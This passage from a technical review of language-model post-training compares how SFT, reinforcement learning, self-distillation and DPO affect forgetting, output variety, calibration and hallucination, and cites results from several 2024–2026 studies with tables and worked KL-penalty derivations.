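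| New task | SFT: gain / loss | SDFT: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

On science and tool use, SDFT and SFT were almost level when gains and losses were added together. SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam, where it gained 18.5 points with losses capped at 3 points, against 7.3 for SFT. In a 14-billion-parameter model, SDFT gained 24.6 points on the bar exam with a loss of 3.0, and SFT gained 19.9 with a loss of 5.3.

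SDFT needed careful settings too. Choosing settings by science accuracy alone raised SFT's score on the new task by 2.2 points but increased its forgetting by 7.1 points. It also increased SDFT's forgetting by 3.2 points. SDFT retained earlier abilities over a wider range of learning rates than SFT, but used about 1.9 times as much compute because the model has to write answers during training.

The most direct challenge to the on-policy account comes from Joshi's team, who reran the experiments of Chen and colleagues. They first used the SFT settings from the released training script, then changed only the learning rate and batch size. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, for instance, they lowered the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 and the batch size from 128 to 16. The table gives the change in accuracy on the new task, followed by the average change on the other tasks.

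| Model and new task | SFT, released settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In all four cases, most of the forgetting disappeared even though the answers still came from the same outside model. Chen's team also tried a lower learning rate in some Self-SFT runs. It reduced forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes. The batch size may account for part of the difference. GRPO still did better in both comparisons with the smaller model, where it lost almost nothing, and it gained more on IFEval with the larger model.

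These reruns don't refute *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared the best SFT runs from a range of settings, with learning rates down to 0.00001 and batches as small as 16, so careless tuning can't easily explain their curves. They report substantial losses at high chemistry accuracy even in a 7-billion-parameter model, while Joshi and colleagues measured a loss of only 1.4 points with a model of the same size and the same collection of questions. Joshi's team also had difficulty reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the SDFT paper, and say they don't know why. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither set of results is a safe estimate of how much forgetting is unavoidable with SFT.

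On-policy studies have shown that reinforcement learning usually preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than SFT at similar accuracy, and that training on recently sampled answers can produce much of this benefit without a policy-gradient algorithm. Joshi's team have shown that training on outside answers doesn't have to cause severe forgetting, and that suitable settings nearly close the gap on several tasks. The bar exam results suggest that the gap is harder to close when the new task demands a larger change. On-policy training also seems less sensitive to the choice of settings, which helps developers who can't test every earlier ability.

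Much of the ability that both sides measure as lost may only be hidden. Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage in tests where the model writes its own answer. At the highest learning rate, these scores fell by about 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 on tests with fixed options. After training on the bar exam with the best combined settings, mathematics fell by about 19 points with SFT and 2 with SDFT, while instruction following fell by about 23 with both. Testing the same mathematics with multiple-choice options would help separate lost knowledge from trouble producing an answer.

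### Forgetting across a series of tasks

Reinforcement learning does not always preserve old abilities so well. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because the models had probably seen similar data in pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence, from medical questions and navigation to financial charts. The model forgot less with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, than with SFT, but its losses were still considerable. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3 per cent immediately after training on each task to 48.5 per cent at the end of the series. With SFT, it fell from 62.8 to 40.3 per cent. On outside benchmarks, the average fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT.

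They also dispute the place where *RL's Razor* measures drift. What determines performance on an old task is the model's behaviour on prompts from that task, and drift on new prompts is informative only if the two kinds of prompt are similar enough. They prove that

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum answer length and D the average KL per token on the old task, measured along answers that the old model would write. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a D of 0.0001 nats guarantees that accuracy changes by at most 10 percentage points. If D is 0.01, the limit is 100 points and guarantees nothing. Low drift on old prompts is therefore enough to rule out forgetting, but high drift need not cause any. This leaves room for drift on new prompts to be a good predictor in one experiment and a mediocre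 one in another.

A training signal can also cause problems by pulling the model away from its own answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, studied self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a relative of SDFT whose teacher sees extra information such as a correct solution or feedback. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. With a fixed teacher, SDPO raised accuracy in competition mathematics from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent in the first stage, while GRPO reached 44.7 per cent. By the end of the series, the SDPO model's accuracy had fallen back to 34.4 per cent in mathematics, and its accuracy in tool use had dropped from 48.9 per cent before any training to 9.9 per cent. When the teacher was updated quickly to follow the student, the model collapsed during the third task. The model trained with GRPO finished above the original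 model in every category.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference with an extension of the lemma. In the three-answer example, a teacher that has seen a solution of type C might give B a probability of 0.25 and C a probability of 0.75. Every answer is still correct, but the KL from the base model is 1.47 nats instead of 0.92. The extra 0.55 nats come entirely from the teacher's preference between two correct answers. That preference may reflect only a habit of formatting or of setting out the reasoning, but SDPO reinforces it at every token. Sampling from the student determines which text the teacher corrects, but not how far the corrections move the student from the base model.

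The same argument applies to SDFT in principle, but Wang's team didn't test it. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with SDFT learned science and then tool use, and it retained both science and its general abilities well. SFT did nearly as well once they lowered its learning rate and batch size for the second task. These experiments covered only two tasks, though, and SDPO's worst failures came after the second task.

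### Forgetting within a single task

A model can even forget parts of the task it is being trained on with reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a prompt contributes nothing if all the sampled answers are correct or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. A problem that the model has mastered therefore drops out of training for a while, and updates from other problems can damage the solution. If the damage is slight, some answers fail and the problem returns to training. But if the model stops producing any correct answers to the problem, it has none to relearn from.

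Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect by saving the successful answers from GRPO runs and using them for SFT. They trained one copy of the initial model on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers in random order. They then measured "unrecovered loss", the average gap between the best accuracy a model had reached on each problem and its current accuracy. The original order produced a larger loss in all six combinations of model and task. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order. Noise inflates this measure because it uses the best of several scores, but it does so for both orders. The answers were also identical, so the difference must come from when the model saw them.

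The original order also reached higher peak accuracy, and in two of the six cases its final accuracy was better. A changing selection of answers can evidently help a model learn to solve new problems while making it more likely to forget how to solve old ones.

Real reinforcement learning can't train on answers in a random order, because future answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored successful answers and mixed some of them into later training with an ordinary SFT loss. This reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. For Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points and final accuracy rose from 34.4 to 41.3 per cent. The exception was a set of puzzles in which letters stand for digits. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had little to forget on these puzzles, because it stalled at 31.8 per cent after losing solutions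 that it could no longer sample. With stored answers, it reached 58.6 per cent. The stored answers came from earlier versions of the model, so making the training data less on-policy reduced forgetting in these experiments.

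## Preference training, variety and calibration

No program can check the quality of an essay or advice, so developers score answers with a reward model trained on people's preferences. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score, after subtracting a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Lambert describes preference training as mainly changing a model's style, with a smaller gain in capabilities. But rewarding style can also make the model's answers less varied and its probabilities less reliable, and much of this effect follows from the mathematics of the training objective.

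### The best model under a KL penalty

Let p(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and π(y) the model's probability after training. For each prompt, reinforcement learning maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π ‖ p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[π\*(y)/p(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

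β ln Z − β D(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible model. It multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model assigns two good answers the same probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. The higher-scoring answer becomes exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the other.

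| | Higher-scoring answer | Other answer | Effective number of answers | Drift (reverse KL), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 1.79 | 0.11 |
| β = 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.04 | 0.65 |

The effective number of answers is the number of equally likely answers that would be as unpredictable as the model's output. In the usual reward model, a difference of 0.1 in score means that a rater would choose the higher-scoring answer about 52.5 per cent of the time. With a weak penalty, this slight preference is therefore enough to almost remove an answer that nobody considers wrong.

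A low KL divergence from the starting model doesn't guarantee that a preference-trained model has kept its variety. Keeping only one of two equally likely answers adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence, however long the answers are.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is correct, but the probability can be very small. With β at 0.02, the less favoured answer has a probability of 0.7 per cent, so a sample of 16 answers would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the objective itself specifies a concentrated distribution. If so, a better optimiser would only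 reach that distribution more reliably.

Giving all correct answers the same reward does not restore variety either, because under a KL penalty they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Without the penalty, the average reward is the same whether the model uses all the correct answers or only one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

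In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, and a network can't adjust every answer independently. The formula therefore shows which way training pushes a model, but not how much variety a particular model will lose.

### DPO and answers the model would not write

DPO, which trains on the pairs directly, uses the same formula in reverse. If the trained model is the optimum for some reward, that reward must be β ln[π(y)/p(y)] plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves this loss:

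−ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/p(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/p(rejected)] )

Before training, π and p are the same model, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. DPO therefore starts by giving equal weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly.

The loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the chosen answer changes relative to that of the rejected answer. With β at 0.1, it falls from 0.69 to 0.13 if the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 20 nats and the rejected answer's stays the same. It falls by the same amount if the chosen answer's log-probability drops by 10 nats and the rejected answer's drops by 30. The model is then less likely to write either answer, and the probability has moved to other texts that no rater compared. Razin and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood displacement.

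DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often generated by other models. If the current model would rarely generate either answer in a pair, the loss adjusts the probabilities of two unlikely answers without sampling the ones the model typically gives. On-policy reinforcement learning instead scores answers sampled from the current model.

Pushing down an unlikely answer also shifts probability toward the likeliest one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and training pushes down the third. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. After one large step, with a step size of 1 on the scores, the probabilities are 0.654, 0.344 and 0.002. The rejected token has lost less than one percentage point, while the second token, which was not rejected, has lost almost five. Ren and Sutherland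 (2025) call this the squeezing effect.

*ECHO* (2026) traces a more extreme failure to a shift in the model's final internal representation. Preference training moved the representation in the same direction at every position, for chosen and rejected answers alike, which had little effect on a loss that compares the two. Once this shift had made one token more likely than those the base model would have predicted, the model's writing collapsed, but it still ranked new pairs of answers accurately. Across runs, ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with an external judge's scores, so a developer who tracked only ranking accuracy could have chosen one of the worst models. Penalising the shared shift prevented collapse at up to three times the original training budget.

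### The alignment tax

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether making a model helpful, honest and harmless would weaken its other abilities, an effect called an alignment tax. Their simplest intervention, a long prompt containing examples of good conversations, did not noticeably harm their large models.

The InstructGPT paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found a clearer cost once reinforcement learning changed the weights. Compared with GPT-3, the model got worse at:

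- SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension
- DROP, which tests reading that requires counting or arithmetic
- HellaSwag, the test of likely continuations
- translation from French to English

Ouyang's team reduced these losses by adding a term for ordinary pretraining text to the objective:

E[r(y)] − β D(π ‖ p) + γ E[ln π(pretraining text)]

The method, called PPO-ptx after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, adds a term that rewards the model for continuing to predict the kind of text it saw in pretraining. The coefficient γ sets the term's weight. The model regained performance on all of these tests and surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but remained behind it on the others. PPO-ptx also worked better than a stronger KL penalty, probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts and keeps the model near a reference that SFT has already changed. Other researchers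 have reduced the drop in performance by averaging the model's weights from before and after training.

Definitions of the tax still differ in their starting point. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the drop in general test scores from the pretrained model, so its figure includes damage from SFT. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, start from models that have already had instruction tuning. They define two quantities:

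forgetting = general score before − general score after

alignment gain = preference accuracy after − preference accuracy before

The general score is the average score on tests of knowledge, science, instruction following, Python and school mathematics. Preference accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

Kim's team used DPO to train two models on about 43,000 preference pairs on helpfulness or harmlessness. They compared this with training on a random 5 per cent of the pairs, and on 5 per cent they selected to reduce forgetting. The table shows forgetting and alignment gain in percentage points.

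| Model and goal | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

For Llama, training on a random 5 per cent of the pairs removed 61 to 80 per cent of the forgetting and kept more than 80 per cent of the gain. All the runs made three passes through their data, so the smaller sample also reduced training from 1,000 steps to about 50. Much of Llama's forgetting therefore seems to have come from continuing to train after it had made most of the gain. For Qwen, the random sample roughly halved both the forgetting and the gain, so careful selection made more difference than for Llama.

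After training on all the helpfulness pairs, Llama lost 9.9 points on instruction following and 8.6 on school mathematics, but only two to three points on the multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. In Joshi's SFT experiments, too, most of the damage was on tests that require written answers.

To find out which pairs cause the most forgetting, Kim and colleagues sorted the data by each of several features, split it into fifths and trained a separate copy of Llama on each fifth. One feature was how strongly the reference model already favoured one of the two answers, measured per token. The fifth with the weakest preferences caused 0.08 points of forgetting, while the fifth with the strongest caused 3.48 points and produced a smaller alignment gain. Pairs that differed greatly in length also tended to cause more forgetting. Each fifth contained the same number of pairs, so the amount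 of data can't explain these differences.

Similarity in vocabulary between the preference data and the general tests did not predict forgetting. The fifth of the data with the least similar wording caused 0.95 points of forgetting, and the fifth with the most similar caused 0.85. This is another case in which data shift was a poor guide to forgetting. Kim's team had argued that shared vocabulary makes gradients interfere, but their results support this only for the alignment gain, which fell from 3.80 to 1.67 points as similarity rose.

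This study's alignment gain is a ranking measure, a type that *ECHO* found can stay high while a model's writing collapses. The general scores show that Kim's models did not collapse so drastically, but the figures don't establish that people would prefer the new replies by a similar margin.

### The same training, three different losses

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows how much the tax can depend on the task. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using DPO with an added SFT term to protect the chosen answers. He repeated the training with eight random seeds. In most pairs, the chosen answer was a long analysis and the rejected answer was a shorter version without its figures and dates.

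| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Write a call to a software tool | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

The sorting task required a bare label, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE, and so was the least similar to the long analytical answers. Halfway through training, the model often invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Invented labels later became less common, while the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising, from 15 per cent early in training to 26 per cent at the end, so format was not the model's only difficulty. Yuan suggests that distance from the style of the preference data may explain why some tasks declined more than others, but three tasks are too few to establish this. Performance on the extraction task barely fell, although it also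 had no preference pairs of its own.

More than 96 per cent of the growth in the margin between chosen and rejected answers came from making the rejected answers less likely. The SFT term also changed the weights, and Yuan did not run a version without it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the squeezing effect caused the loss of accuracy.

The scoring rule affected the results nearly as much as the training did. At the midpoint, extraction accuracy was 61.6 per cent under a strict rule that treated "Item 1" and "1" as different answers, and 98.8 per cent under a rule that accepted both. Under the strict rule, a change in style would have looked like a loss of ability.

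### Loss of variety

A model can keep its accuracy and still give almost the same answer every time. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). The reinforcement learning models handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their outputs were less varied.

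Yang and Holtzman (2025), cited in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), measured variety as the effective number of plausible next steps at each point in a model's writing. This number fell from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in aligned ones. If those numbers held over ten steps, a base model would have an effective total of about 62 billion continuations, and an aligned model about six.

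West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where predictability is a disadvantage. They asked several versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10, 1,500 times each. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained models chose 7 far more often, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version chose 7 most of the time.

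They also had the models play rock paper scissors and a game of hide and seek against a program that could see the probability of each move. The program always countered the likeliest one. These are the net scores of the 70-billion-parameter models, in percentage of rounds won minus percentage lost:

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
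| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Both SFT and DPO made the model easier to predict, while the final reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 changed little. These games matter mainly as a measurement, since a one-line program can already generate random numbers. Unlike creative writing, they have a known best distribution.

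West and Potts had human judges compare four-line poems on four everyday subjects. On every subject, they judged a poem by the base model the most original and one by a post-trained model the most pleasant. Their overall preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The study is small, with only 15 poems on each subject, but if the raters who supply preference data have similar tastes, training on their choices will reward pleasantness but not originality.

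### Familiar wording and narrow teachers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related cause called typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people favour what is familiar, and Zhang's team report that raters in preference datasets systematically favour familiar text too.

The KL formula shows why a slight bias could have a large effect. Suppose that the reward for an answer includes a bonus of α ln p(y), which is higher for text the reference model finds likely. The optimum then becomes proportional to

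p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β)

If two answers are equally good but one starts out twice as likely as the other, training with α and β both at 0.1 makes it four times as likely. Lowering β to 0.02 makes it 64 times as likely, so the rarer answer can almost disappear even if raters don't dislike it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because much of the loss can occur before a model sees any preference data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage. They drew 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

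| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The demonstrations for Think came from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that narrow demonstrations caused Think's early drop in variety and left little for DPO to remove. Instruct's SFT started from a Think model that had already been through SFT, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that varied demonstrations can restore some of the variety that narrow ones removed.

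Reinforcement learning alone preserved nearly all the variety. This need not contradict the KL formula, because the Olmo team used rewards that a program can check and no KL penalty. These models also improved less, solving 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, against 93 per cent for Think. They probably kept more variety partly because training had changed them less.

The lost variety may be partly recoverable. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for many answers at once. Asking West and Potts's models for ten random numbers in a row also made the overall frequencies more even, although the post-trained models then repeated numbers much less often than chance would predict. Karouzos's team argue that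 changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but the only such change they tested, suppressing the Think models' written reasoning, did not restore variety.

### Loss of calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known with two graphs of confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but it matched less closely after post-training.

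The objectives of pretraining and reinforcement learning explain why this can happen. Suppose answer A is right for 70 per cent of a set of similar questions and answer B for the other 30 per cent, and the model can't tell which questions are which. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.70, so pretraining encourages calibration. In reinforcement learning, if the reward for a correct answer is 1, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If the model starts out calibrated and β is 0.1, the KL formula multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, which raises A's probability to 99.2 per cent.

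Accuracy also rises, from 58 to almost 70 per cent, because the model now rarely guesses B, but the model becomes badly overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes calibration getting worse even when accuracy improves. It adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

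Raters and reward models can add to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. The chat format also affects confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by a user.

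Post-trained models are also more sensitive than base models to small changes of wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version on paraphrased questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual wordings, and averaging over paraphrases did little to improve its calibration. A larger share of the chat model's uncertainty came from the wording of the question.

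Not all post-training harms calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same tasks with SFT, GRPO and DPO. The SFT model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.034). GRPO raised accuracy closer to the model's already high confidence but did not correct the overconfidence itself. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT repaired earlier damage to its calibration. For the tasks with written reasoning, SFT used correct answers that the model itself had produced.

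The repair used examples chosen for the tested tasks, including some in which the model judged its own answers, so it doesn't imply that ordinary instruction tuning preserves calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites Zhu and colleagues (2023), who identify instruction tuning and synthetic data as main causes of miscalibration. Another approach, *BaseCal* (2026), uses signals from the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence estimates while keeping its better answers.

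### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

Post-training is partly meant to narrow a model's output. A base model that answers a question in one sample and adds an advertisement in the next has more variety than an assistant, but that variety doesn't help users, and neither does a wider range of wrong answers. A drop in variety therefore doesn't show harm unless we know which kinds of output were lost.

Where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues suggest measuring variety twice, once among all the answers and once among only the correct ones. If training removes errors and leaves the correct answers as varied as before, only the first measure falls. If the second falls too, the model has also lost acceptable alternatives. The share of the loss that remained among correct answers differed widely by task:

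| Task | Share of the lost variety that was among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

So nearly all the narrowing on HumanEval came from the removal of faulty programs. One weakness of the method is that it needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, so a stronger model's figure may include harder questions than a weaker model's. The result also depends on what counts as different. The Think model's correct solutions were rather uniform when compared by program structure.

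A more practical test is to have a model answer the same problem 16 times and take the most common answer, which helps only if the attempts differ. This raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems on a single attempt. One had only reinforcement learning, and the other was Think with its reasoning suppressed. The reinforcement-learning model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from taking the most common answer, compared with 7 for Think. Narrowing had reduced the benefit of extra attempts.

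Creative and contested questions have no single correct answer, so a developer has to decide how much the answers should vary. Think and Instruct each lost 63 per cent of the base model's variety on story prompts, yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. This training helps someone who wants one good story, but it may be worse for a teacher who wants thirty different ones. On questions where people's values differ, Think's answers lost 78 per cent of their variety in meaning. We can't tell from that figure which opinions disappeared, or whether the base model's variety had reflected real points of view.

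## How fine-tuning examples change unrelated answers

Demonstrations can also teach a model habits that nobody intended. If thousands of training answers share a trait, such as confidence or carelessness, one general shift towards that trait makes them all more probable. This can lower the loss faster than thousands of separate changes would, but it also affects answers to questions on other subjects, even when the model is still able to answer those questions well.

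### Facts the model does not know

Suppose a demonstration gives the birth year of an obscure mayor who never appeared in the base model's pretraining data. The model can lower its loss by memorising the year, but also by becoming more likely to state a year for any mayor. Several researchers therefore suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out which questions the base model could already answer correctly, they asked each one with ten prompts. For each prompt, they recorded one answer from greedy decoding and 16 from sampling.

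| Category | Correct answers from the base model | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always, with greedy decoding | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes, with greedy decoding | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only in some of the sampled answers | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned every training answer, and the unknown facts had clearly lowered accuracy on other questions. The next table shows accuracy on highly known facts that were not in the training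 data, for models trained on a single category.

| Training facts | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Across all the mixed sets, a simple formula fitted the overall test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

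Both quantities are fractions of the training set. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should therefore lower accuracy by 4.15 points, and the measured drop was 4.2. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on kinds of questions absent from the training data. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without knowledge to support them.

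### Learning what to guess

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can lower its loss on a group of unfamiliar examples when it can't work out their answers. It can make a "blind guess", the one distribution of answers that best fits the whole group.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four-option questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On these questions, a model can lower its loss per answer from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 2 (0.69) by splitting its probability evenly between B and C instead of across all four options. On new unfamiliar questions, the fine-tuned model moved towards an even split between B and C, but it still favoured the correct letter on familiar ones.

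The same mechanism can make a model more cautious. When Kang's team labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model increasingly answered unfamiliar test questions that way. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's use of the phrase did not depend on what it knew. In reinforcement learning, whether the model guessed or declined to answer depended on the reward. A correct answer scored 2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The model learned to guess when declining also scored −3, and to decline when declining scored 0.

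Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling unknown facts as "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent at the best stopping point. But the model answered only 58.7 per cent of all questions, so it got about 36 per cent of the total right, fewer than before.

Training on unknown facts makes a model get well-known facts wrong. Blind guessing doesn't explain this, because it only applies when a model lacks an answer.

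### Habit or interference between facts

Some of the same researchers have since revised the explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced the effect in newer Qwen and Llama models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93 per cent as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

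They then taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers. If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should do similar damage. But a million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas identifiers lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the damage rose steadily as the base model's internal representations of the invented names became more like those of real cities:

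| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mostly identifier tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One identifier token | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which each place has a key vector. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the inner product of the two places' keys. If the keys are similar enough, "Greece" can outscore "Italy". Because this is ordinary interference, much of what Gekhman's first study measured was probably forgetting.

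The result doesn't rule out a habit of answering without knowledge, because a model could learn to do so only when a question contains an odd identifier. The researchers also measured errors only on facts the model had known, so the results don't show whether it invents more about subjects it never knew.

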